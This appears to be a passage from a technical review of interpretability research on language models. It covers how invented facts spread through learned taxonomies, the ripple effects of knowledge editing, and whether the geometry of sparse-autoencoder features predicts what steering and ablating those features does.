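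All three models extended the property more strongly to the rest of the category than to animals outside it, even those whose embeddings were most similar to the animals in the new fact. Training on more animals strengthened the effect both inside and outside the category. The models had only received true statements about the new property, so part of the increase may reflect a greater tendency to answer "true" to any statement about it. Including a few false statements, such as "a table can dax", would help to separate this tendency from real spread.

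Misra and colleagues also tried to predict the size of the effect from the cosine similarity between embeddings and the overlap between the animals' known properties. In a regression that included both measures, greater similarity on each was associated with stronger generalization in all three models. But the regression did not include category membership, so it can't show whether similarity improves the prediction once the category is known.

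A further test used six animals that share more listed properties with another category than with their own: dolphin, whale, turtle, slug, snail and hippo. A dolphin, for example, shares more with fish than with other mammals. All three models still extended new properties more strongly within the animal's own category, so counting shared properties would have given the wrong prediction for these animals. Similarity could still predict the spread, because the models' later layers may represent dolphins as closer to mammals than the property lists do.

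### Eight invented entities

Sobotka and colleagues used invented facts, which make it easier to tell why a fact spreads because the models' earlier training data didn't mention the entities. One of these facts is "bisder chubbles bragely", where "bisder" is an entity and "chubbles bragely" is a property.

The eight entities form two groups of four, and each group contains two pairs. All eight share two properties, each group shares two more, and each pair shares another two. An entity therefore shares six properties with its partner, four with each entity in the other pair of its group, and two with each entity in the other group. The training text never names the groups, so a model can learn them only from which entities have which properties.

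To measure how facts spread, Sobotka and colleagues gave one entity an extra property P, called the probe, and never mentioned it with the entity's partner, the target. Each of the six entities outside this pair also had a property of its own, called a control. If facts spread along the taxonomy, the model should give the target a higher probability of having the probe than of having the controls. The size of the difference is

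induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ [log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ log p(Cᵢ | f(E))].

Here E is the target, F is a set of sentence templates, and f(E) is a template with the target's name filled in. C is the set of six controls. The outer sum runs over the templates and the inner one over the controls. If the model gives the probe a probability of 0.08 and each control 0.02 in one template, that template contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. An advantage of zero means the model favors neither the probe nor the controls.

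Sobotka and colleagues added these invented facts to the training of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They resumed each model's original training from a saved checkpoint. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 sequences in each batch contained invented facts and the other 28 contained ordinary text. The invented facts made up about 2% to 4% of the tokens.

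Training used 30 sentence templates and testing used 12, including 10 new ones, so a model could not do well just by completing a memorized sentence. The probe and the controls shared a verb, and the test compared only the adverbs after it, which had the same number of tokens.

In Pythia 160M and OLMo 2 1B, the probe was most probable for the entity that had appeared with it in training, and less probable for the target, though still well above the controls. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the training text, the difference between probe and controls disappeared. This is good evidence that the facts spread as they did because of the shared properties, not the invented names or the choice of adverbs.

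The effect also appeared with the much larger batches of Pythia's original training, where the invented facts made up only about 0.1% of the tokens. It developed more slowly, and the model assigned lower probabilities to all the invented properties.

### Recovering the taxonomy from activations

The models' activations changed to match the taxonomy. The average cosine between two entities' activations was highest for partners, lower for entities that shared only a group of four, and lowest for the rest. Partners did not appear together more often than other entities, because each training sequence listed the entities in random order. The models must therefore have grouped entities by their shared properties.

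Sobotka and colleagues then tried to reconstruct the whole tree. Their clustering method groups the eight entities into the four pairs with the smallest total cosine distance, then joins those pairs in the same way. It recovered the tree perfectly from OLMo 2 1B and almost perfectly from Pythia 160M, but not from either model before training on the invented facts.

The method always produces a balanced tree, which makes the task easier, but eight entities can still be arranged in such a tree in 315 ways. A random guess would be right about 0.3% of the time. Each published tree comes from a single training run, though the averages by shared group cover three runs.

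These results link similarity to the spread of facts only at the level of groups. Sobotka and colleagues do not report whether the cosine between two entities predicts how much a fact spreads from one to the other. They also average all six controls, although two belong to entities in the target's group of four and four belong to more distant entities. If facts spread more between more similar entities, the two closer controls should be more probable for the target than the other four.

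The formula of Saxe and colleagues gives a rough estimate. Suppose that each entity's vector consists of six shared properties, each with a value of 1, and a unique part with a squared length of 2. The whole vector then has a squared length of 8, and a new fact about the entity would extend to its partner with a value of 6/8 = 0.75, to the other pair in the group with 0.5, and to the remaining entities with 0.25. Without the unique part, the value for the partner would be 1, and the model would apply the new fact to the partner as readily as to the entity it was learned for. Measuring the two sets of controls (the other pair and the remaining entities) separately would show whether real models have this gradual decline.

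### What strengthens and weakens the effect

The effect was stronger when the models had longer ordinary training before they were taught the invented facts. Sobotka and colleagues started Pythia 160M from checkpoints between 0 and 143,000 steps, and OLMo 2 1B from checkpoints between 0 and 1.9 million steps. With a few exceptions, later checkpoints had a higher induction advantage. They used the same learning rate for all of a model's checkpoints, so differences in learning rate cannot explain this.

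Among models that received the same amount of invented text, the effect was weaker in larger ones. The Pythia models ranged from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the smallest had the strongest effect. The effect was also stronger in OLMo 2 1B than in OLMo 2 7B.

Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models memorize each fact separately before they have much need to use the groups, while smaller models store the facts more slowly and benefit from representing what the entities share. They tested part of this explanation on the Pythia models and found that larger models memorized the facts faster and that their advantage was already lower during the first 1,000 steps.

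That fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because models of different sizes differ in other ways too. Each model kept the learning rate from its original training, which could have contributed to the difference. Larger models might also represent the entities as less similar to one another from the start. A better test would compare models once they have memorized the facts equally well, or give the larger models more invented text. Developers usually train larger models on more data, and Sobotka and colleagues leave open whether the effect of size would remain under those conditions.

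It would also help to measure how similar partners are in models of every size. If partners become less similar relative to other entities as models grow, a rule based on similarity would correctly predict less spread in larger models. If the similarities stay the same, a rule fitted on a small model would overestimate the spread in a large one.

After the invented facts stopped appearing in training, both the facts and the models' tendency to extend them faded within a few hundred steps. A prediction made at the end of a short round of training may therefore fail for the finished model, unless later training text continues to support the same groups.

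Sobotka and colleagues also trained models on one set of groups, then regrouped the same entities and gave them new shared properties. The models gradually forgot the old groups, but they extended facts along the new groups less strongly than models that had never learned the old ones. So a model that has learned a company's old product catalog and is then trained on a reorganized one may extend new facts about those products less reliably than it would for products it had never encountered.

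In the last experiments, Sobotka and colleagues trained Pythia 1B and OLMo 2 1B only on the shared properties and stated the probe and the controls in the prompt. After a few repetitions of these statements, the models extended the probe to the target more strongly than they extended the controls. When the prompt implied different groups from those in training, the models increasingly followed the prompt as the number of examples grew. Predictions based on similarities learned in training are therefore least reliable when the prompt contains many examples that group the concepts differently.

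The taxonomy was small and perfectly regular. Sobotka and colleagues expect a larger or less regular one to weaken the effect without reversing it, but they have not tested this. The invented facts also appeared in every batch, far more regularly than rare facts do in ordinary text. When the researchers added the facts less often, the models failed to memorize them, so the researchers could not measure how far they would spread.

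### Side effects of editing a fact

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model's weights without retraining the model from scratch. It tests predictions more directly, because researchers can edit one fact and then measure the change in many others. They call these further changes ripple effects, and some are desirable. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should probably also give Arabic as his main language, but facts that don't depend on his citizenship should stay the same.

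Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to predict these effects from the similarity of gradients. For each fact, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the model's original answer. Their score, GradSim, is the cosine between the gradients of the edited fact x and a related fact y:

GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(aᵧ | qᵧ)),

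where q is a question and a is its answer. They compared this score with how well the model answered the related question after the edit. They used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B.

The correlation was as high as 0.85, but the results formed two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. Two clusters can produce a high correlation even if the score predicts little within either. Calculating the correlation among successful edits alone would show whether GradSim predicts how far a change spreads once the edit has worked.

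A more serious problem is that GradSim only worked for facts that were supposed to change, so it wouldn't help a developer predict which unrelated facts an edit will damage. For facts that the edit should have left alone, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in the answer's probability. They take this as confirmation that the score is specific to desirable ripple effects.

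Gradient similarity also doesn't indicate whether a change makes sense. The gradients for "Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of" and "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" were very similar, and after the models were edited to make DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, they completed both with "Syria". The high similarity correctly predicts that the edit will spread to the negated sentence, although this spread is an error. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked what language DiCaprio speaks. The gradient for that answer was more similar to the edit's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

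The gradient formula suggests why the right answer can be hard to predict. If the gradients for "citizen of the United States" and "speaks English" are similar, an edit that makes the first less probable should also make the second less probable, but it won't necessarily make Arabic replace English. To predict that replacement, a researcher would have to compare the gradient for the new citizenship with the gradient for "speaks Arabic", and would need to know in advance that Arabic is the right answer.

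Similarity was more informative about whether edits would carry over to another language. Qin and colleagues edited facts in Chinese or English in the bilingual model Baichuan and asked about them in the other language. The gradients for the two languages had similarities near zero, and the edits mostly failed to carry over.

Comparing gradients takes a lot of memory. For a model like LLaMA2-7B, the gradient for each fact has about 7 billion numbers if all the weights are included, while an activation vector has 4,096. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) therefore proposes to predict ripple effects from the cosine between the activations for two facts. This requires one run of the model per fact, and only up to the last of the layers that matter most for the edit. The paper distinguishes effects on other facts about the same entity, such as a person's other attributes after an edit to their birthplace,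 from effects on seemingly unrelated facts with similar representations. The second kind is a better test of whether similarity helps, because one could find the first kind just by listing facts about the same entity.

*PersonaEdit* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that concepts with similar hidden vectors may share some of the model's computation, and that this may affect how far an edit spreads. It uses the vector at the last token of the subject's name, from the layer to be edited. This is a sensible choice because it compares facts where the weights change. But if questions about a person's citizenship and language both begin with the name, they have the same vector there, because the model has not yet processed the rest of the question. The vector may help predict which people an edit affects, but it cannot distinguish these two facts about the same person.

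*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) reports that one of the best editing methods of the time severely affected 16.51% of unrelated facts. To reduce this damage, it proposes selecting facts closely related to the edited one and retraining the model on them during the edit. A developer could use similarity to choose which facts to check or retrain first, but should also check a random sample of dissimilar facts, because checking only the most similar ones would miss any damage elsewhere.

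## Predicting what an internal feature does when it is changed

If two features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) have similar decoder directions, steering with either one adds a similar vector to the model's activations. The two features should then have similar effects, so a researcher who has measured one effect could use it to predict the other. The prediction requires only the SAE's weights and some measured features, but its accuracy depends on how the later layers respond to the added vector.

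### From similar directions to similar effects

Let φ be anything that the model computes after the steered layer, such as the score of a word or the strength of a feature in a later layer. Steering with feature f adds αd_f to the activation h. For small steps, Duan approximates the resulting change as

Δφ ≈ α ∇φ(h) · d_f.

The gradient ∇φ(h), or downstream sensitivity, measures how quickly φ changes as each entry of the activation h increases on its own. A small step along a feature's direction therefore changes φ by about the step size times the dot product of the sensitivity and that direction.

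If a researcher steers with another feature g at the same strength and on the same text, the two effects differ by α ∇φ(h) · (d_f − d_g). This difference can be large even for close neighbors. Suppose d_f is (0.6, 0.8) and d_g is (0.8, 0.6), so their cosine is 0.96. If the sensitivity ∇φ(h) is (1, 1), a step of size 1 with either feature changes φ by 1.4, but if it is (4, −3), the same step changes φ by 0 with f and by 1.4 with g.

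The effects of similar features agree more reliably across many later quantities. If the sensitivities of those quantities were spread evenly over all directions, the correlation between the effects of f and g would equal the cosine between d_f and d_g. A neighbor with a cosine of 0.9 would then account for 81% of the variation in the target's effects, and one with a cosine of 0.4 for 16%. Real sensitivities are uneven, so some differences between directions matter more than others. At the last layer, the inner product uᵀ Cov(W) v accounts for this unevenness. At earlier layers, the right weighting also depends on the layers in between and on the text.

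The approximation can fail for large steps, because it assumes the sensitivity stays the same throughout the step. Many later features have a threshold. Suppose a later feature is off and its score must rise by 1 before it turns on, and steering raises the score by 0.6 for each unit of α. Steps of 0.5 and 1 leave the feature off, but a step of 2 turns it on with a strength of 0.2. The approximation predicts no effect for any of these steps, because the gradient is zero while the feature is off.

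The effect of ablating a feature also depends on the feature's current strength z, and is about −z ∇φ(h) · d_f. If two features have identical decoder directions but strengths of 10 and 0.1, their ablation effects differ by a factor of 100. Decoder directions contain no information about z, so their similarity should predict the effects of steering better than those of ablation.

### Predicting how cleanly a feature steers

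Duan tried to predict how consistent each feature's effect is and how many other features it disturbs, rather than what the feature does. The study covers GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with public SAEs. The SAEs differ in type, so a difference between two settings could come from the model or from the SAE.

In each setting, Duan steered with 300 features, one at a time, by adding each feature's decoder direction at the last token of a 48-token passage, with α set to 1. Each feature's passages included some where it was highly active, some chosen at random, and some where it was weak or inactive.

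The measure of consistency is stability. If Δᵢ is the list of changes in all the word scores in passage i, and Δ̄ is the average of these lists over n passages, then

stability = (1/n) Σ cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄).

If the changes for two passages are (1, 0) and (0, 1), their average is (0.5, 0.5) and the stability is 0.71. If both changes are (1, 0), the stability is 1. Another version uses the absolute values of the cosines, so an effect that sometimes reverses does not lower the stability.

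Duan measured side effects by counting the features in a later layer whose strength changes by more than 0.05, using a fixed panel of frequently active features. This count is called collateral. Collateral per unit of effect is the count divided by the size of the change in word scores.

Duan computed the predictors before steering. One group, called geometry, describes the feature's weights: the lengths of its encoder and decoder directions, the cosine between them, and its crowding,

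crowding = (1/K) Σ |cos(d_f, d_g)|,

where the sum runs over the K features g with the largest absolute cosines to f. Other predictors describe how often and how unevenly the feature is active, which features are active with it, and how its decoder direction directly changes word scores. The full set in the table below leaves out activation size, which Duan used as a baseline. Ridge regression, a form of regression that keeps the weights small to reduce overfitting, combined the predictors.

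The table gives rank correlations between predicted and measured values for held-out features. Stability here is the version that penalizes reversals, and collateral is the plain count.

| Setting | Property | Activation size | Crowding | Geometry | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | stability | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-70M | stability | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-2B | stability | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
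| Llama-3.1-8B | stability | −0.02 | not reported | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 small | collateral | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | collateral | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | collateral | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | collateral | 0.25 | not reported | 0.54 | 0.63 |

Geometry predicts better than activation size in every row, although in Gemma the advantage for collateral is small. In GPT-2, geometry predicts almost as well as the full set. In Pythia, geometry hardly predicts collateral at all, while the direct effect on word scores alone predicts it with a correlation of 0.59.

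Geometry predicts collateral partly because it reflects the size of the steering effect. Decoder directions in the Llama dictionary differ in length, so the same α gives a larger step for some features than for others. Longer directions changed word scores more (rank correlation 0.73), and larger steps tend to disturb more features. When Duan predicted collateral per unit of effect instead of the plain count, geometry's correlation in Llama was only 0.27, and the full set's was 0.47.

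Duan removed the part of stability that effect size and the feature's usual activation strength could explain, then predicted the rest. The correlation for geometry alone fell from 0.52 to 0.37 in GPT-2, from 0.37 to 0.15 in Llama, and from 0.29 to 0.07 in Gemma, but rose from 0.39 to 0.50 in Pythia. The full set did better than geometry in GPT-2 (0.56), Llama (0.37) and Gemma (0.24), and about as well in Pythia (0.49). So in Llama and Gemma, decoder and encoder geometry alone predicted little about stability beyond what effect size and activation strength explain.

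### What crowding measures

The best single predictor differed by model and by outcome. For collateral, it was crowding in GPT-2 (correlation 0.47) and the size of the direct effect on word scores in Pythia (0.39) and Llama (0.46). For stability, it was crowding in Pythia (−0.36, so more crowded features were less stable), the length of the encoder direction in Gemma (0.35), and the length of the decoder direction in Llama (0.37).

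The first-order argument suggests why crowded features might have more side effects. If a neighbor has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the steered feature, a step of length 1 along the steered feature also moves the activation by 0.4 along the neighbor's direction. Any later computation that responds to the neighbor may then respond to the step. Steering a feature with many such neighbors may therefore affect many later computations.

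A nearest-neighbor rule or a Gaussian process uses the values measured for similar features, whereas crowding measures only how close a feature's neighbors are. If a feature for months and a feature for legal terms each have a cosine of 0.5 with all their nearest neighbors, they have the same crowding, whatever those neighbors do under steering. The values measured for other features affect only how much weight the regression gives to crowding.

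Duan's results therefore show that the similarity structure contains information about side effects, but they don't show that similar features have similar side effects. The sample would also be poor for testing a nearest-neighbor rule, because the smaller Llama dictionary has about 32,000 features, and a random sample of 300 would include a given feature's nearest neighbor only about 1% of the time.

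Even if every feature in the dictionary were measured, many would have no close neighbor to predict from. The average crowding of the sampled features was 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.37 in Pythia, 0.26 in Llama and 0.18 in Gemma. If the correlation between two features' effects equaled their cosine, a neighbor with a cosine of 0.39 would account for 15% of the variation in the target's effects, and one with a cosine of 0.18 would account for 3%.

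### Choosing features before steering

To test whether the predictions were useful, Duan ranked held-out features by predicted cleanliness, meaning high stability and low collateral per unit of effect. Stability here is computed from absolute cosines. GPT-2's ranking used geometry alone, and the others used the full set. Duan took a "clean" group from the top of the ranking and a "messy" group from the bottom, each with 25 to 32 features and similar predicted effect sizes, then steered both groups on new passages.

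| Setting | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral per unit of effect, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.61 / 0.54, significant | 3.49 / 4.01, significant |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80, significant | 0.68 / 0.71, not significant |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21, not significant | 0.43 / 0.45, significant |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 / 0.21, not significant | 0.21 / 0.28, significant |

The screen worked for both properties only in GPT-2, and the collateral result there is not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Llama, the clean features had 26% less collateral per unit of effect, and the two groups had almost the same effect size. In Pythia, the clean features disturbed slightly more of the later features in total (25.9 against 23.3), and their collateral per unit of effect was lower only because their effects on word scores were larger.

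The clean group should also do better than a random group, because a developer without a screen would choose features at random. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the clean group was significantly more stable. In Gemma, its collateral per unit was almost the same as the random group's (0.433 against 0.434), so the screen identified features to avoid but not unusually good ones.

These steps were small. In the three settings other than Llama, steering changed the next-word probabilities by an average KL divergence of at most 0.007 (0 means the probabilities are identical). Changing what a model writes would probably take much larger steps, for which the first-order argument is weaker. Duan also repeated the GPT-2 test with α at 0.5 and 2. The clean features were more stable at every strength, but their advantage in collateral was no longer significant when α was 2.

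The result also changed when Duan repeated the Llama experiment at the same layers with SAEs four times as large. The predictors still worked better than frequency or activation size on held-out features, but ranking features by all the predictors no longer produced a significant difference in stability or collateral. Ranking only by direct effects on word scores gave more stable features but did not significantly improve collateral. Features can also change when an SAE is retrained with another seed, so researchers should refit and test a screen for each SAE.

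### Features that point toward what they change

A researcher can also compare a feature's direction with the direction of something it might change. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this comparison finds the features that affect one another between two layers. This differs from testing whether similar features have similar effects, but both test the assumption that researchers can tell what a feature does from its direction.

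Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to the activation. Droste and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the activation after layer 7 of Pythia-160M, on the output of layer 8's MLP, and on the activation after layer 8. They then looked for triples of features, one from each SAE:

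- a state feature, already present after layer 7;
- an update feature, which the MLP of layer 8 adds;
- a target feature, present after layer 8.

They ran the model on 20 million tokens and kept 262,735 triples whose features occurred together often enough to study. For each triple, they removed the update feature from the MLP's output wherever it and the state feature were both active, and measured the target's strength again:

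ablation score = (average strength before − average strength after) / standard deviation of the target's strength.

An effect counted as strong if its score was at least 2 in either direction. The table groups the triples by the cosine between the decoder directions of the update and target features.

| Update-target cosine | Triples | Strong effects | Share with strong effects | Share of all strong effects |
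|---|---|---|---|---|
| any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |
| at least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| at least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |

Strong effects were almost five times as likely when the cosine was at least 0.7. A rule that predicted strong effects only from such cosines would have high precision but would miss 94% of them. A cosine below 0.7 is almost no evidence against a strong effect, because 13.8% of the triples below 0.7 had one, compared with 14.5% of all triples.

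Adding the cosine between the state and target features does not help much. In 88.0% of the strong triples, both cosines were below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4.

Two features can turn on a target together even if neither points closely toward it. Suppose a target turns on when its score exceeds 1, and a state feature and an update feature each contribute 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Removing the update feature lowers the score to 0.6 and turns the target off, although the update feature could not have turned it on alone.

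The decoder cosine also leaves out part of what determines the effect. Removing the update feature changes the target's score by −z_u e_t · d_u, where z_u is the update feature's strength, d_u is its decoder direction, and e_t is the target's encoder direction, which determines when the target is active. The decoder cosine ignores z_u and uses the target's decoder direction instead of e_t. A better test of what the weights can predict would use the encoder direction and each update feature's average strength.

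The 70.2% may also be higher than a researcher would find from the weights alone, because Droste and colleagues had already run the model and discarded triples whose features rarely occurred together. Many pairs of features with similar directions may never be active on the same token, in which case removing one could not affect the other. The triples are not independent, because the same update and target features can appear with several state features.

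Two standard deviations can also be a small change for a rare feature. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of tokens, always with a strength of 1. Its standard deviation over all tokens is then about 0.1, so turning it off where it is active changes it by about 10 standard deviations. Some of the strong effects may therefore come from partial reductions in rare features.

Cosine similarity performed better in a larger model, Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues found 231,198 triples between layers 21 and 22, but ablated only the 30,000 that ranked highest on a score calculated from the features' activations. Of these, 12,139 had strong effects, and both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of those, compared with 88.0% in Pythia.

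They also ranked the Gemma triples by cosine and took the top 30,000. Ranking by update-target cosine found 68.2% of the known strong effects. Ranking by state-target cosine found 13.8%, and a random choice of 30,000 triples would find about 13%, so state-target cosine was nearly useless. These percentages cover only the triples that Droste and colleagues ablated. The remaining 201,198 triples may contain many more strong effects, so the share of all strong effects that cosine would find in Gemma is unknown.

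### Close matches that are never active

The artificial model that Bal built makes it easier to see why a close match can fail, because its concepts are known exactly. The model squeezes 32 concepts into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of these 22, Bal found the closest decoder direction in two SAEs, one well trained and one deliberately poor, and ablated the matching feature. The measure of success is

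specificity = change in the concept's output / average change in the other concepts' outputs.

A value near 1 means that ablation affects the intended concept no more than the others. When the results from both SAEs were pooled, the cosine correlated with the logarithm of specificity at 0.657, which accounts for about 43% of the variation. The well-trained SAE had closer matches and more specific effects, so part of this correlation may come from the difference between the two SAEs. Bal retrained both SAEs and calculated the correlation separately for each, using only active matches, which gave the 0.86 and 0.47 reported above.

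Many matches failed because the feature was never active when its concept was present, so ablating it changed nothing. This happened for 17 of the 22 concepts in the poor SAE and for 2 in the good one. Only about a tenth of the poor SAE's matches had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, so most of its failures involved directions that did not match well.

The two failures in the good SAE are more surprising, because their cosines were above 0.999 in absolute value. In each case, the model had represented two concepts by opposite directions, and the SAE had learned one feature for both. An SAE feature cannot have a negative strength, so it was active for one concept and off for the other, and ablating it had no effect on the second. Steering with a negative strength did produce the second concept, with specificities of 310 and 203.

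The same decoder direction therefore predicted steering very well and ablation not at all. To predict steering, a researcher should keep the sign of the cosine, because a neighbor at −0.9 probably has the opposite effect. To predict ablation, they should also run the encoder on passages about the concept and check that the feature is active, which takes much less computation than an ablation experiment.

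Bal tried the same comparison on a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts, each with eight passages about the concept and eight about other things. Bal used the difference between the average activations on the two sets as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the concept's direction, and one of these features was never active on its concept. The median specificity for the seven was 1.63, so ablation affected the intended concept only slightly more than the others. Seven cases are too few to estimate how often matches fail in real SAEs.

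Duan's results don't help much with rarely active features either, because the study excluded features that were almost never or almost always active. The features it sampled were active on about 1% to 2% of passages on average.

### Predicting effects from a feature's own weights

For some effects, a researcher can calculate the downstream sensitivity directly from the weights, without a similar feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* applies the model's final normalization to each decoder direction and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to find the words that the feature should directly make more likely.

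The paper treats a feature as tied to a particular word or idea if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens. One such feature in Gemma-2-9B gives high scores to "your", "yours" and their equivalents in several languages. About a quarter of the features in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B met these conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost none did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last layer.

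To check the predictions, the paper ablated 100 of these features in each tested layer of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the passage where each was most active, and measured how much the score of the feature's top word changed. It paired each feature with a comparison feature from the same layer that was active at the same position but not tied to a word. Across 16 sets of tests, the predicted feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, while the comparison feature's was between 0.02 and 0.13.

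This is strong evidence that the weights can identify a word that a feature affects. But the test used each feature's most favorable passage and looked at only one word, so it doesn't show how well the weights predict the whole effect or its size in ordinary text.

Other features affect attention in the next layer instead of promoting a word. An attention layer sets how much each token draws on other tokens by comparing its query with their keys. The paper multiplied decoder directions by the weights that produce queries and keys, then selected features that should have an unusually strong influence on this comparison. In each set of tests, ablating the features selected for their effect on queries changed attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as ablating comparison features. For features selected for their effect on keys, the median was at least 9 times as much.

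These calculations use the target feature's own weights, so we don't need to copy a neighbor's value to predict a direct effect on words or on the next layer's attention. Copying could still help predict effects that develop over several layers, which these calculations leave out. A test of whether similarity improves predictions should therefore use the weight-based prediction as a baseline.

### One feature with different effects in different contexts

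The downstream sensitivity depends on the text, so changing the same feature may have different effects in different texts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same feature in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded how the scores of all words changed each time. They checked whether the changes pointed in one direction, varied within a few shared directions, or were scattered. The experiments used three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features.

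Some of the features help the model recall facts, such as which country a city is in. Others were active in at least 90% of the model's correct answers on tasks defined in the prompt. In one such task, the model sees a sequence of random words followed by a target word, and must give the target word when the sequence appears again.

The table adds up the results for the three SAE types. It includes only features with at least eight usable contexts, and it counts a feature separately for each prompt-defined task.

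| Pattern of effects | Features for facts | Features for prompt-defined tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 | 3 |
| A few shared directions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Scattered | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 | 159 |
| Other | 26 | 0 |
| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of the features for facts had effects in one consistent direction, and another 19% had effects within a few shared directions. Almost all the features for prompt-defined tasks had scattered effects or no assigned pattern. Hoang and colleagues point out that a feature that helps copy a word should raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on particular words varies even though its function is consistent.

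These features were important to the model's answers. In one task, the model had to learn from the prompt which word went with a given pair of other words. Ablating nine features together reduced its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature can therefore strongly affect the model's answers even though its average effect on word scores predicts little.

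The labels depend on the cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and the absence of a pattern does not prove that a feature's effects are inconsistent. But Duan's steering results at the same layer of the same model also suggest inconsistency. Stability was about 0.2 in Gemma, which means that a feature's effect in one passage had little in common with its average effect.

Stability was about 0.8 in Pythia and 0.6 in GPT-2, but only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama. One possible reason is the number of layers after the steered one, which was one in Pythia, four in GPT-2, 13 in Gemma and 15 in Llama. The surrounding text can change the effect further at each additional layer. Steering at several layers of the same model would test this explanation without the other differences between the four settings.

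A feature's effect can vary between passages, which limits what a researcher can learn from a neighbor. If a feature's effect in one passage is a poor predictor of its effect in another, a neighbor's effect in a different passage is unlikely to be a better one, because the feature already has a cosine of 1 with itself. The researcher should therefore steer with the known feature and the target on the same passages, so that the later layers start from the same activation. Properties that do not depend on the direction of the effect, such as its size, may be easier to predict across passages.

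To test copying directly, a researcher could choose pairs of features whose decoder directions have different cosine similarities, such as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The researcher would steer with each feature separately, using the same step length and the same passages, and then compute the cosine between the two features' effects on word scores. If similar directions have similar effects, this cosine should be higher for pairs with more similar decoder directions. The researcher could also subtract each feature's direct effect, calculated from its weights, to see whether the remaining effects are similar too.
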